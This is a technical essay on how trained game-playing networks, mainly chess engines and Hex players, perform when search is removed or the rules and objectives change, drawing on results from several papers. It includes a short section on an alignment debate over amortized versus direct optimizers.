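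Ratings from different papers are hard to combine. *CHSM8* (2026) rated the three networks of Ruoss and colleagues against Stockfish. The network with 9 million parameters got 2403, compared with 2025 in the original tournament. The one with 136 million got 2584, compared with 2259, and the largest got 2505, compared with 2299. Although the networks were the same, the smallest rated 378 points higher in *CHSM8*, and the middle one ranked above the largest.

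It's also unclear whether such networks play like grandmasters. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a Leela network without search won all five games against a person rated above 2100. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) studied the same network and preferred the word "master". They point out that the rest of the evidence comes from fast online games and matches between programs, and that nobody has tested such a network at classical time controls.

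Miłosz and colleagues trained the network further through self-play without search, but the best of many versions gained only 16.6 ± 8.3 Elo points. Before this training, the network solved 99.9% of mate-in-one puzzles, 92.6% of mate-in-three puzzles and 58.0% of mate-in-five puzzles. The solve rate falls partly because one wrong move anywhere in the line fails the puzzle. If we assume that the rest of the line is about as hard as a typical puzzle one move shorter, we can estimate how often the first move was right by dividing each solve rate by the rate for mates one move shorter. The estimate is 94% for mate in three and 75% for mate in five, so the first move is also harder to find in longer mates.

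Search still makes play much stronger. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that one network rose from 1,658 Elo without search to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, although the last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points. A much smaller network, trained to imitate the first, reached 2,873 with the same number of searches. Search improves on a weak estimate, but here it didn't make up for the difference between the two networks.

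The top chess engines all use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, taken from an April 2026 engine list, but these are on yet another scale.

### Storing search results in a value function

AlphaZero passes the visit shares from its search back to the policy output, but doesn't train the network on the values the search worked out. Hamrick, Bapst and colleagues (2019), in *Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates*, proposed a method called SAVE that keeps these values. Its network estimates $Q_\theta(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The tree search treats this estimate as the result of one earlier visit:

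$$\text{search estimate} = \frac{Q_\theta(s,a) + R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_n}{n+1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of simulations that have tried the action, and $R_1$ to $R_n$ are their returns. If the network rates an action at 0.6 and three simulations return 0, 0.1 and 0.1, the search's estimate falls to 0.8/4, or 0.2.

After the search, SAVE trains the network on a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_Q\mathcal{L}_Q + \beta_A\mathcal{L}_A, \qquad \mathcal{L}_A = -\,\mathbf{p}_{\text{MCTS}}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p}_\theta$$

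The first part, $\mathcal{L}_Q$, is an ordinary loss for learning from rewards. The amortization loss, $\mathcal{L}_A$, converts the search's and the network's values into probabilities and trains the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's. The next search then starts from a better estimate, and training stores its results in the network too.

Hamrick and colleagues tested SAVE on tasks in which an agent stacks blocks to connect points or cover obstacles. Each step could have tens of thousands of actions, and the simulator was too slow for more than 10 or 20 simulations. With 10 simulations per step in training, SAVE clearly beat both Q-learning, which learned without search, and a search that used 1,000 simulations but didn't learn from them.

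A version without the amortization loss learned only from the actions the search had recommended. It rarely tried bad actions, so its network kept overrating some of them. In two of the three tasks, giving this version a larger search budget at test time could make it worse, because the search also used the network's values at its leaves. More search usually reduces errors in the estimate, but not when the leaf values are too inaccurate.

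If the reward changed after training, the old values would still affect SAVE's search through the starting estimate for each action and the values at the leaves. The starting estimate would soon lose influence, since after ten simulations of an action it makes up only one eleventh of the average. The leaf values would affect the search for longer, because every simulation that stopped before the end of the task would add another value learned from the old reward.

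### Estimation error and a changed objective

Let $\hat V$ be the trained value function, $V_{\text{old}}$ the exact values under the objective used in training, and $V_{\text{new}}$ the exact values under a new objective. The error under the new objective has two parts:

$$\hat V - V_{\text{new}} = \underbrace{(\hat V - V_{\text{old}})}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{(V_{\text{old}} - V_{\text{new}})}_{\text{change of objective}}$$

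A larger network or more training games can reduce the estimation error. The other part of the error depends only on the two objectives, so it would remain even if the network fit the old objective perfectly.

Fitting a rule more closely to the old goal can make it perform worse on a new one. Suppose the heater gets a new owner who is usually away in freezing weather and wants settings of 0, 2 and 1. The old rule, which chooses 0, 1.5 and 3, has a penalty of 4.25. If an engineer closes the amortization gap for the old owner, the settings become 0, 1 and 3 and the penalty rises to 5. Solving each day afresh for the new owner reduces the penalty to zero.

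Search under the old terminal scoring can correct only the estimation error. If a programmer also installs the new scoring, look-ahead can reduce both parts of the error. By a standard result for discounted tasks, a full search to depth $D$ leaves at most $\gamma^D$ times the largest error in the leaf values. With a discount factor of 0.9, a search seven steps deep could still leave up to 48% of that error. Chess has no discount, so this bound guarantees no improvement there.

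The gaps of 412, 478 and 440 Elo points measure how well a trained estimate replaces search when the objective stays the same, so they are not evidence that search would recover a similar amount in the game where a king has to cross the board.

In a control experiment that comes closer to a change of objective, Miłosz and colleagues trained the same Leela network further on puzzles alone. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating in full games dropped by about 258 points. A puzzle always has a winning line, while most positions in a game don't, so the training may have taught the network to favour attacks that don't work. The experiment changed both the training target and the kinds of positions, so it can't separate their effects.

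### Is an amortized system a different kind of optimizer?

Some alignment researchers apply the distinction to whole AI systems. On their account, a direct optimizer works out the best action for its objective when it has to act. With enough computing power it may find a plan unlike anything it has done before, so its safety depends above all on the objective. An amortized optimizer applies a function it learned earlier. Its behaviour in a new situation depends on how that function generalises, so the choice of training data matters as well as the choice of reward.

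They conclude that amortized systems are probably safer, because their behaviour should stay closer to the training data. They also expect future systems to combine search with trained estimates, as AlphaZero does.

The account implies that a purely amortized system doesn't aim at its reward when it acts. The reward shaped the function during training, and afterwards the system runs the function without it. Giving the system a new reward would therefore not change its behavior until training resumed.

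Critics doubt the conclusion about safety. A system that learns from its own experience could use more computing power to collect more experience, which might include the same harmful plans a direct optimizer would find. Removing those plans from the data could be as hard as keeping a search from finding them. They also point out that almost any behaviour can count as modelling a distribution, so describing a system that way doesn't show that it is harmless. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues learned from a planner's evaluations and acquired much of the planner's skill.

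Critics also object to the formula from Bayesian inference that supporters have used to define direct optimization. The formula picks a distribution $q$ over an unknown $\theta$, given data $x$, by minimising $\mathrm{KL}[q(\theta;x)\,\Vert\,p(x,\theta)]$. Critics say the second term should be $p(\theta\mid x)$, because $q$ is a distribution over $\theta$ alone and $p(x,\theta)$ is one over $x$ and $\theta$ together. They are right about the notation, but the same $q$ minimises both expressions, because $p(x,\theta) = p(\theta\mid x)\,p(x)$ and $p(x)$ is fixed once the data are known.

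The critics are more persuasive when they say that inferring an unknown is a strange model for choosing an action, and that simply picking the $y$ with the lowest loss would be enough. The supporters' formula for amortized optimization is also too narrow, because it assumes a set of solved examples. Amos's objective-based loss lets a system learn without any, so the quality of someone else's solutions need not limit the system.

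The two sides also disagree about whether a feed-forward network, which passes its input through a fixed series of layers, could optimize directly in a single pass. Supporters of the distinction think powerful search of this kind is unlikely because it normally needs repeated steps and branching. Critics reply that nobody knows what architecture direct optimization requires and that feed-forward networks can compute a huge range of functions. Others caution that skilful, goal-directed behaviour doesn't prove a network searches, since training could have produced heuristics with the same effect.

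Ruoss and colleagues' experiments with network depth fit either view. They varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with sixteen and 79.5% with thirty-two. More layers leave room for more steps of calculation, but they can also help a network compute better heuristics. Other researchers found signs of look-ahead within a single pass when they examined the internals of a Leela network.

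Some systems can use more than one pass. A language model, for example, can write out a plan and read it back as input to later passes, which gives it the repeated steps that a single pass lacks.

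## How well do trained chess networks play when the game changes?

The rules of chess set the starting position, the legal moves in each position, and how finished games are scored. Researchers have tested trained networks, without further training, on variants that change one or more of these. Only a change in scoring changes the objective. But a new starting position or new legal moves can also make a network play badly, so a poor result in a variant doesn't by itself show that the old objective caused it.

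Changing the starting position does not change the exact value of any position. That value depends only on what can happen from there on, so a perfect value function for chess would stay perfect if the pieces started in a different order. A trained network may still play worse because its training included few or no such positions, and this loss is entirely estimation error.

Changing the legal moves changes the exact values of positions. If castling were abolished, a king in the centre would be in more danger, although both players would still be trying to give checkmate.

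A new win condition changes the values because the players have a different goal. It is the only one of these changes that tests retargeting, and it is the hardest to find in isolation.

### Familiar rules, unfamiliar positions

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer with about 270 million parameters, following the recipe of Ruoss and colleagues. For each of about 525 million positions, the network learned to pick the move that Stockfish 16 rated best from 1,968 possible moves. It has no value output and doesn't search. It also doesn't receive a list of legal moves, so it can choose an illegal one.

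Before training, the researchers removed about 2.5 million positions in which a side had more pieces of some type than it starts with, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Both can happen in real games when a pawn promotes. This let the researchers test the network on kinds of positions it had never seen. They also used starting positions from Chess960 (Fischer random chess), which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns into one of 960 arrangements, and artificial positions with up to four white rooks and fifteen white knights.

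| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions from games | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Extra pieces, from games | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Same-coloured bishops, from games | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Many rooks and knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

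The network had clearly learned how the pieces move, even in positions well outside its training data. It made four illegal moves in the unusual puzzles, all involving a pinned piece (one that can't move without exposing its own king), and it handled 338 other puzzles with pinned pieces correctly.

The last column is harder to interpret. A puzzle usually has only one good move, but a starting position has several, so disagreeing with Stockfish at the start of a game may not be a mistake. With fifteen knights against a bare king, many moves probably win. The network's choice was among Stockfish's top ten in 88.8% of the Chess960 starting positions, but those positions have at most 20 legal moves, so a random choice would be in the top ten at least 50% of the time.

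In 695 of the 959 shuffled positions, the network opened by pushing the c-pawn or the d-pawn two squares, compared with 267 for Stockfish. Both are standard first moves in ordinary chess, and the network still played them when the pieces behind those pawns were different.

Mészáros and colleagues also ran tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, at levels 0 to 4 on a scale that goes up to 20. Each pair played 100 games. The network scored 61% in standard chess and came third of six. In Chess960 it scored 36% and came fifth, although 99.36% of its moves were legal. Relative to the five engines' average rating, it fell nearly 240 Elo points, from about 105 above to about 132 below. A lack of opening knowledge can't fully explain the drop, because a full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in every Chess960 game, and the network still played worse from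 there.

On Lichess the drop disappeared. The network was rated 1550 in very fast standard games and 1571 in Chess960. A rating in a variant only compares a player with others who play that variant, and the researchers suggest that human players also lose strength in Chess960 because they rely on remembered openings and patterns. The mix of opponents also differed, with people making up 14% in the standard games and 57% in Chess960. The tournament is better evidence because the opponents were the same in both games.

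Ruoss and colleagues found a larger drop with their smallest network, which has 9 million parameters. It played other programs on Lichess and reached a rating of 2054 in standard chess and 1539 in Fischer random. The network chooses only among legal moves, so the drop must come from poor choices. The two ratings come from separate pools, so the 515-point difference is only a rough measure.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, attribute a similar collapse to the 270-million-parameter network, but the published rating is for the small one. In their own experiment, they trained simple classifiers to tell from the large network's internal activity whether a position contained a given feature, such as a knight outpost, a secure square for a knight deep in enemy territory. Classifiers trained on standard positions recognised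 outposts with 83.6% accuracy in standard positions and 72.4% in Chess960. For control of the centre, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 72.9%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. They may be right, but part of the fall could come from the classifiers, which had also seen only standard positions. The experiment also didn't measure how well the network played.

None of these tests changed the objective, although Chess960 does slightly change the legal moves because it needs an adapted castling rule. The results are a baseline. A network can fall from third place to fifth just because the positions are unfamiliar, so anyone testing a new win condition has to separate that drop from any drop caused by the new objective.

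### Horde: a new objective for one side

Mészáros and colleagues went further with Horde, a variant in which White has only 36 pawns and Black has the usual pieces. White still wins by checkmate, but White has no king, so Black wins by capturing every white piece. The variant therefore changes only Black's objective.

Unfortunately, Horde changes more than the objective. Its starting position is very different from that of ordinary chess, with some of White's pawns on the back row, where pawns can never be in ordinary chess. The legal moves also differ slightly, since White has no king to keep out of check.

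Standard Stockfish plays for checkmate, so Fairy-Stockfish, a version that supports variants, replaced it, again at levels 0 to 4. Its programmers had built in the new win condition. Nobody could do that for the network, because its only input is a line of text describing the position and it has no terminal scoring to edit.

It came last, with 15% of the points. Its wins were distributed as follows.

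| Opponent | Wins as White, out of 50 | Wins as Black, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Level 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Level 2 | 10 | 11 |
| Level 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Level 0 | 11 | 21 |
| Total | 31 of 250 | 45 of 250 |

The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, which must be a mistake. In its own results, the engines won 205 of those 250 games and drew none, which leaves 45 wins as Black. The total for both colours is 76, which matches the score of 15%.

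Mészáros and colleagues infer that the network plays better with a normal army and a new goal than with 36 pawns and the usual goal. Even with the corrected figure, the network won more often as Black, the side with the normal army. But the other engines did too, and Black won 613 of the 1,000 games they played against each other.

A fairer comparison is with another weak player on the same side of the board. Playing White, with the old objective, the network won 20 of 200 games against the four stronger engines, and the level 0 engine, the weakest, won 11. The network was therefore at least as good as that engine, and the difference is small enough to be luck. Playing Black, with the new objective, the network won less than half as often as the level 0 engine (24 games compared with 54), a difference much too large to be luck.

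This is what one would expect if the old objective were limiting the network's play, although the raw wins give the opposite impression. It isn't proof, because playing against a wall of pawns may be harder for the network than playing with one, whatever the objective. Level 0 is also an odd opponent to measure against, since Stockfish weakens its play by adding noise to the search, and that noise might weaken it more on one side than on the other.

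The network also attempted illegal moves in Horde. Only 95.96% of its moves were legal, 94.74% as White and 97.18% as Black. If the errors were independent, it would have about an 80% chance of attempting at least one illegal move in 30 moves as White, and about a 58% chance as Black. Its trouble with Horde is therefore partly a failure to follow the rules, but that can't explain its poor result as Black, because it made fewer illegal moves on that side.

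The network won some games as Black, even though nothing had told it Black's objective, because capturing pieces helps under both objectives. In ordinary chess, a player with more material usually wins, so the network had learned to take undefended pawns, and in Horde taking pawns is Black's goal. Guarding the king also remains useful, because White can still give checkmate. The paper describes this as the network learning that captures are good, but the network's parameters were fixed throughout the test, so the preference came from ordinary chess.

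Horde is therefore a mild test of a new objective. The game where a king has to cross the board would be a harsher test, because habits from standard chess would hurt the player. Even in Horde, the network's Lichess rating was 1178, based on only 50 games. That was better than 8.4% of players, compared with 48.5% in standard chess.

The result also doesn't settle the question about planners. This network has no search, so it couldn't have used the new win condition even if someone had specified it. A program like AlphaZero could, at least where its search reaches the end of a game.

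### What a clean test would hold fixed

To test a planner properly, a researcher would take a trained AlphaZero-type program and change only how it scores finished games. The starting position, legal moves, network parameters and number of simulations per move would stay the same. A move generator would supply the legal moves, so the program couldn't lose by making illegal ones. Its only information about the new objective would then come from the finished games its search reached.

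Its win rate alone would mean little, since the new game might be easy or hard for any program. It needs two others to play against under the new rules. One is a blank program, which uses the same search and the new scoring but gives every unfinished position a value of zero and every move an equal prior. The other has a network trained from scratch for the new objective. If $E$ stands for Elo in the new game, the share of the new network's benefit that the old network provides is

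$$\rho = \frac{E_{\text{old network}} - E_{\text{blank}}}{E_{\text{new network}} - E_{\text{blank}}}$$

Suppose the blank program has a rating of 1000 and the newly trained one 2000. If the program with the old network reaches 1300, $\rho$ is 0.3, and the old training still helps. If it reaches only 800, $\rho$ is −0.2, and the program would do better without its network. The same was true of the corridor agent with a shallow search.

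The researcher would have to repeat the test with different search budgets, since a deeper search depends less on the network. Testing the old value output with equal priors, and then the old policy output with a constant value, would also help show which output weakens play.

The choice of objective matters as much as the controls. If the only change were that stalemate counted as a win, the old values would still be right in most positions, so almost any method would look successful. At the other extreme, the researcher could make the player who delivers checkmate lose.

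Flipping the sign of an ordinary chess network's value output doesn't give correct values for the reversed game, in which the player who is checkmated wins. Suppose a player can either give checkmate at once or make a move that leaves the opponent no legal reply except checkmate. The position is worth 1 to that player in both games, because they can choose the first move in ordinary chess and the second in the reversed game. Flipping the sign gives −1 for the reversed game. The error arises because the old value is based on both players trying to give checkmate, and under the new rule both try to avoid giving it.

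### Tests that come close

Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) come closest to this design in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*. They ran tree search with an old network in new games, including the board game Hex with its win condition reversed, against a network trained for the new game. In most cases where the win condition or board shape changed, the old network won hardly any games. The comparison didn't include a blank program, so a win rate near zero can't show whether the old network was useless or actively misleading.

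*Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (Qi, 2026) proposes a rule under which White loses if it completes a threefold repetition, which would normally be a draw. Black may still draw by repetition. The legal moves and starting position stay the same, so the rule changes only the objective, and the change is small.

Qi first had Stockfish play under the new rule without retraining it or changing its terminal scoring. A filter removed any white move that would bring about a position for the third time, and Stockfish chose from the rest. The filter applied only to the move about to be played. Deeper in the search, a repetition by White still counted as a draw, so White could play towards one that the filter would then block. Black's search gave no credit for forcing White into a repetition.

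Across seven set-ups with different search depths and different levels of willingness to accept a draw, the rule reduced the number of draws and could raise both sides' winning rates. White's increase seems odd because the rule penalises White. Qi's explanation is that White, unable to repeat, had to look for active moves, which sometimes won. The filter enforces the new rule from outside Stockfish's search, so these results can't show how Stockfish would plan if its search treated a repetition as a loss.

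Qi also roughly measures how little this objective differs from the old one. The study collected about 10,000 positions in which a network trained under the standard rules chose to repeat. On average, that network rated them at 5.1 hundredths of a pawn in White's favour, and a network trained under the new rule rated them at 3.9. If the values really differ by about a hundredth of a pawn, the old evaluation would serve almost as well as a new one, and success in retargeting would prove very little. The new network was much weaker than Stockfish, so its ratings are only a first estimate.

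Language models offer another way to study this question, because a person can tell them the new objective. Rada and Lisý (2026) ran a related experiment with noughts and crosses in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, but they changed only the game's description. In one version, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is equivalent to noughts and crosses because the numbers can be arranged in a 3-by-3 grid where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. A harder version adds 5 to every number and raises the target to 30.

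Six small and mid-sized models each played 100 games per version against a perfect opponent. Four chose optimal moves at least as often in the harder disguised version as in the plain game. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite rose from 95.6% to 99.1%, although it named the underlying game in only about a quarter of its reasoning summaries. The other two got worse, with GPT-OSS 120B falling from 90.1% to 77.9%. Most of the models could apply what they knew to rules that looked new, but the objective was the same in every version.

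Reversing the game would take one sentence in the prompt, stating that three in a row now loses. Rada and Lisý already grade every move with an exact solver, which would only need the sign of its terminal scores flipped because it recomputes all the other values. The difficulty is finding a suitable game. The reversed version of Nim, another of their games, is a standard textbook example, so a model could remember the answer. Reversed Connect Four is less well known, but the strongest models they tested, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, lost all ten of their ordinary games to a plain tree search. If a model loses every game before the objective changes, its losses afterwards can't show whether it adopted the new goal.

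## How much must a game-playing network relearn when the rules change?

If a trained network plays a new game badly, its owner can train it further on that game or start again from random parameters. The better choice depends on how much good play under the old rules has in common with good play under the new ones. In its study of altered chess rules, DeepMind measured how much play differed between separately trained networks. Researchers at Maastricht University and Facebook AI Research moved trained networks from one game to another, including between two games that differ only in who wins.

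### Nine altered versions of chess

To find out what chess would look like under other rules, Tomašev and colleagues trained AlphaZero from random parameters on ordinary chess and on each of nine variants. Eight variants change the legal moves, for example by banning castling or letting pawns step sideways. The ninth changes only how finished games are scored. Stalemate, in which the player to move is not in check but has no legal move, is a win for the side that forces it instead of a draw.

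Each network trained for 1 million steps on batches of 4,096 positions, and self-play used AlphaZero's usual 800 simulations per move. Training used each self-play position 0.12 times on average, so self-play must have produced about 34 billion positions per variant.

The researchers trained from scratch instead of trying to save some of this work by starting from the classical network. They chose AlphaZero because it needs no prior knowledge of a game, and a fresh start also keeps patterns learned from classical play out of the results. Their choice therefore doesn't show that adapting the classical network would have failed.

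To compare the variants, they estimated what each piece is worth. For every variant they took 10,000 self-play games at one second per move and fitted a very simple evaluation to the results:

$$g_w(s) = \tanh(w^{\top} d), \qquad \ell(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[(z - g_w(s))^2\big]$$

The list $d$ contains a constant 1 and five differences, which are how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens the player to move has than the opponent. The weights $w$ determine how much each difference counts, and the function tanh maps the weighted sum to the range from −1 to 1. Fitting finds the weights that best predict the game result $z$. Dividing every weight by the pawn's weight then gives piece values in pawns.

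| Variant | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Stalemate wins | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Pawns may always advance two squares | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns may move sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

By these figures, a player who is a rook ahead and two pawns behind leads by 3.63 pawns in classical chess, 2.76 when stalemate counts as a win, and only 0.99 when pawns can move sideways.

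The queen's value drops from 9.5 to 5.92 with sideways pawns, but these values are measured in pawns, and the pawn itself has changed. All four pieces fall in value by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9, as one would expect if the pieces stayed much the same and the pawn became that much stronger. A queen is worth 3.1 knights in classical chess and 3.3 with sideways pawns.

The rook's fall from 5.63 to 4.76 pawns when stalemate counts as a win is harder to explain. A stronger pawn would lower every piece's value by the same proportion, but the rook loses 15%, the queen 6% and the knight 3%. Some of the rook's fall may be noise, and the paper gives no margins of error. The classical figure of 5.63 is also above the 4.5 to 5.5 pawns that the usual systems give a rook. Tomašev and colleagues count this variant among those whose piece values resemble classical ones.

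Even exact piece values would tell us little about the inside of the networks, because they are fitted only to piece counts and game results, not to AlphaZero's own value output. A network might need large internal changes to play a variant in which the pieces keep their values. It might also need only small changes when the values shift, if, for example, a few late layers could absorb a general rise in the value of pawns.

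### How far apart are the openings?

The policy outputs allow a more direct comparison. Tomašev and colleagues sampled opening sequences of 20 half-moves (ten moves by each side) from one network's policy output, without search, and checked how likely the other network's policy output made the same sequences. The measure is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p\,\Vert\,q] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{s}\sim p}\big[\log p(\mathbf{s}) - \log q(\mathbf{s})\big]$$

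Here $\mathbf{s}$ is a sequence, and $p$ and $q$ give its probability under the first and second networks. The researchers estimated the average from 10,000 sequences. They always drew the sequences from whichever game had fewer legal moves, because the divergence is infinite if $q$ gives zero probability to a move that $p$ would play.

Between classical chess and the stalemate variant, the divergence was 2.59 nats in one direction and 2.50 in the other. It was 5.24 when players could capture their own pieces, 13.19 without castling, 20.28 when pawns could move only one square at a time, and 24.23 when they could move sideways.

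A divergence of 2.59 nats means a typical classical opening is about 13 times less likely under the stalemate network than under the classical one. The ratio averages only about 1.14 per half-move over the opening's 20 half-moves. For sideways pawns it is about 3.4 per half-move, which compounds to 33 billion over the whole opening.

Some of that larger figure comes from the new moves. AlphaZero made a sideways pawn move 11.4% of the time, and the probability the network gives to such moves leaves less for the classical ones. The stalemate variant has no new moves, so its 2.5 nats reflect only changed preferences. Those changes may not come from the rule, since two networks trained separately on classical chess would also differ somewhat, and the paper has no such pair for comparison.

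Tomašev and colleagues also asked how many extra moves a classically trained player would have to consider in order to match a specialist in the variant. They first turned a set of move probabilities into an effective number of candidate moves:

$$m(s) = \exp\Big(-\sum_a p(a \mid s)\log p(a \mid s)\Big)$$

If three moves have a probability of one third each and the rest have none, $m$ is 3. To combine two players, the researchers took the larger of the two probabilities for each move and rescaled the results to add up to 1. The number of extra moves is the combined player's $m$ minus the classical player's.

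Suppose the classical player splits its probability equally between moves A and B, and the specialist splits its probability equally between A and C. The combined player gives each of the three moves a probability of one third, so the classical player has to consider one extra move.

For the stalemate variant, the difference between the specialist network's move probabilities and the classical network's starts near zero and grows slowly during the opening. When pawns can move only one square, the specialist and classical networks already differ on the first move. The specialist gives four one-square pawn moves a combined probability of 60%, while the classical network gives them 13%.

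The number can also be negative. When pawns may always advance two squares, the specialist gives a 66% probability to opening with a two-square advance of the queen's pawn, while the classical network gives it 38% and spreads the rest more widely. The result is −1.8 because the classical player already considers more moves than it needs, though it would still have to learn to play that move more often. The measure counts candidate moves and does not cover how a player evaluates the resulting positions, so the count can be low even when the value output is badly wrong.

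### Where stalemate changes the result

Comparing openings is also a poor way to measure this rule's effects, since stalemates happen at the end of games. Vladimir Kramnik, the former world champion, studied AlphaZero's games for the paper and found the openings and middlegames very similar to those of ordinary chess, but the endgames significantly different.

His main example is king and pawn against king. In ordinary chess, the defender can often hold a draw because the attacker can keep the pawn only by stalemating the defending king. Under the new rule, that stalemate wins. A value function that is exact for ordinary chess gives such a position a value of 0, a draw, when the correct value is now 1. The same is true of some positions with king and two knights against king.

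In the new variant, 37.2% of decisive games ended in stalemate. That figure overstates how much the rule matters, because AlphaZero often gave stalemate in positions where it could also have given checkmate. Both score 1, so the scoring didn't favor either.

Kramnik expected more decisive games and a bigger advantage for White. At one minute per move, White's average score was 51.1%, compared with 50.8% in classical chess. He concluded that good defenders can usually avoid the endings that the rule turns into losses.

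A classical network given the new terminal scoring might therefore play this variant quite well, because its search would correct the value of an ending that looks drawn whenever a forced stalemate was close enough to find. It would make its mistakes earlier, when deciding whether to trade pieces into such an ending. Tomašev and colleagues didn't test this program, so any estimate of how many points it would lose is a guess.

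### Moving a network into another game

Soemers and colleagues reused previously trained networks. Their games came from Ludii, a system that describes hundreds of board games in one language and builds the network's inputs and outputs from each game's description.

As in AlphaZero, the input is a stack of board-sized grids, here called channels. One channel might mark the first player's pieces, and another the destination of the last move. The move output is a similar stack. The network applies the same small filters everywhere on the board and then pools the results into one value, so it can run on a board of any size or shape.

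To transfer a network to a new game, the program has to match the old game's channels to the new game's. Most have an obvious counterpart. Pieces are matched by name. If a piece has no namesake in the other game, the program picks the piece whose written rules need the fewest edits to match.

Moves are represented by one channel in games where players only place pieces, and by 49 in games where pieces travel, for different combinations of horizontal and vertical distance. When a channel in the new game matches one in the old game, the program copies the old channel's parameters. A channel without a match gets zeros if the network will play without further training, and random parameters if it will be trained more.

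By design, this matching ignores how the games are scored. In Hex, for example, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides with an unbroken chain. In misère Hex, the player who completes a chain loses. Every channel matches, so a network trained on Hex transfers to misère Hex with its parameters unchanged, even though wins and losses are reversed.

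Soemers and colleagues trained a separate network for each version, for 20 hours on 8 graphics processors and 80 processor cores. They then had the transferred network play 300 games against the one trained for the new game. Both used tree search with 800 simulations per move.

| Trained on | Moved to | Score at once | Score after 20 more hours | The same, with final layers reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
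| Hex, 11×11 | Misère Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 98.33% | 93.00% |
| Misère Hex, 11×11 | Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 45.33% | 41.00% |
| Hex, 19×19 | Misère Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 3.33% | 0.67% |
| Hex, 9×9 | Hex, 11×11 | 56.33% | 73.00% | 72.67% |

Without further training, no network won a game when the objective was reversed. Networks trained on five sizes of ordinary Hex board all scored 0% at misère Hex, and the misère network scored 0% on all five ordinary boards, over a total of 3,000 games. Changing the board size hurt performance far less. The network trained on the 7×7 board even won 76.67% of its games on the 13×13 board, although this figure overstates how well it transferred, because networks for large boards completed fewer rounds of training in their 20 hours.

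The search couldn't compensate for the old network's values, probably because the game is long. A chain across an 11×11 board needs at least 11 stones, so the shortest possible game, counting the opponent's replies, lasts 21 half-moves. For most of the game, nearly all of the 800 simulations would have stopped at unfinished positions and used values learned under the opposite rule.

### What 20 more hours bought

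Without further training, the network from ordinary Hex lost every game of misère Hex to a network trained only on misère Hex. After 20 hours of further training on misère Hex, it beat that network in 98.33% of games, so learning the opposite objective first was a large advantage. The result also means that the misère network was still far from its best, and that the earlier losses were to a beatable opponent.

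There was no such gain in the other direction. The score of 45.33% over 300 games is close enough to 50% that the difference could be due to chance.

The transferred networks had 40 hours of training in total, and their opponents had 20. This comparison is fair for someone who already has a network for the old game, because the first 20 hours of training are done. A fair test of whether ordinary Hex is good preparation for misère Hex would need opponents with 40 hours of misère training.

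We also can't tell how quickly the old network recovered, because Soemers and colleagues published scores only for the start and the end. If it caught up with a fresh network after two hours, adapting to the new objective would have taken a tenth as long as the original training. Other researchers used a version of AlphaZero for general game playing and found that starting from a trained network can significantly shorten training on a variation of a game it has learned.

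The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, in which the team randomized the parameters of the final layers before the policy and value outputs. They hoped this would help when the old policy was too poor to generate useful games. The reset changed little for Hex and misère Hex. One explanation is that the useful knowledge lies in earlier layers, which might detect patterns such as two chains one stone short of joining. A player needs to notice these whether joining them wins or loses. But 20 hours may also be long enough to relearn the final layers from any starting point, and the team didn't examine what the layers computed.

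Starting from an old network can also be worse than starting from random parameters, an effect researchers call *negative transfer*. After its extra 20 hours of training, the network from the 19×19 board scored 3.33% at misère Hex against an opponent that had trained on the game for the same time from random parameters. But the 19×19 network was already weak. On its own board, each of the networks from smaller ordinary boards beat it in more than 90% of games. Its initial weakness may therefore have mattered more than the reversed objective.

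### How far to trust the scores

Another set of experiments used Diagonal Hex, in which two cells count as connected only if they sit diagonally, at opposite ends of the edge between two neighbouring cells. Networks trained on Diagonal Hex at five board sizes played ordinary and misère Hex without further training, and their win rate was 0% in 25 of the 30 pairings. The five exceptions were all on the 19×19 board. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the value output may have contributed to the failures, because ties are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex and impossible in Hex.

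They ran the further training for these pairings twice. The second round was meant to equalise the sizes of the competing networks, but the paper lists the networks for Hex and Diagonal Hex as already having 222,464 parameters each. The second round therefore seems to have been a repeat, yet the scores changed a lot. The network moved from the 11×11 diagonal board to the ordinary 11×11 board scored 6.33% the first time and 42.33% the second. The one moved from the 7×7 diagonal board to the same target scored 15.33% and then 56.33%. Luck in the 300 test games would explain about 6 points either way, so most of the variation must come from training.

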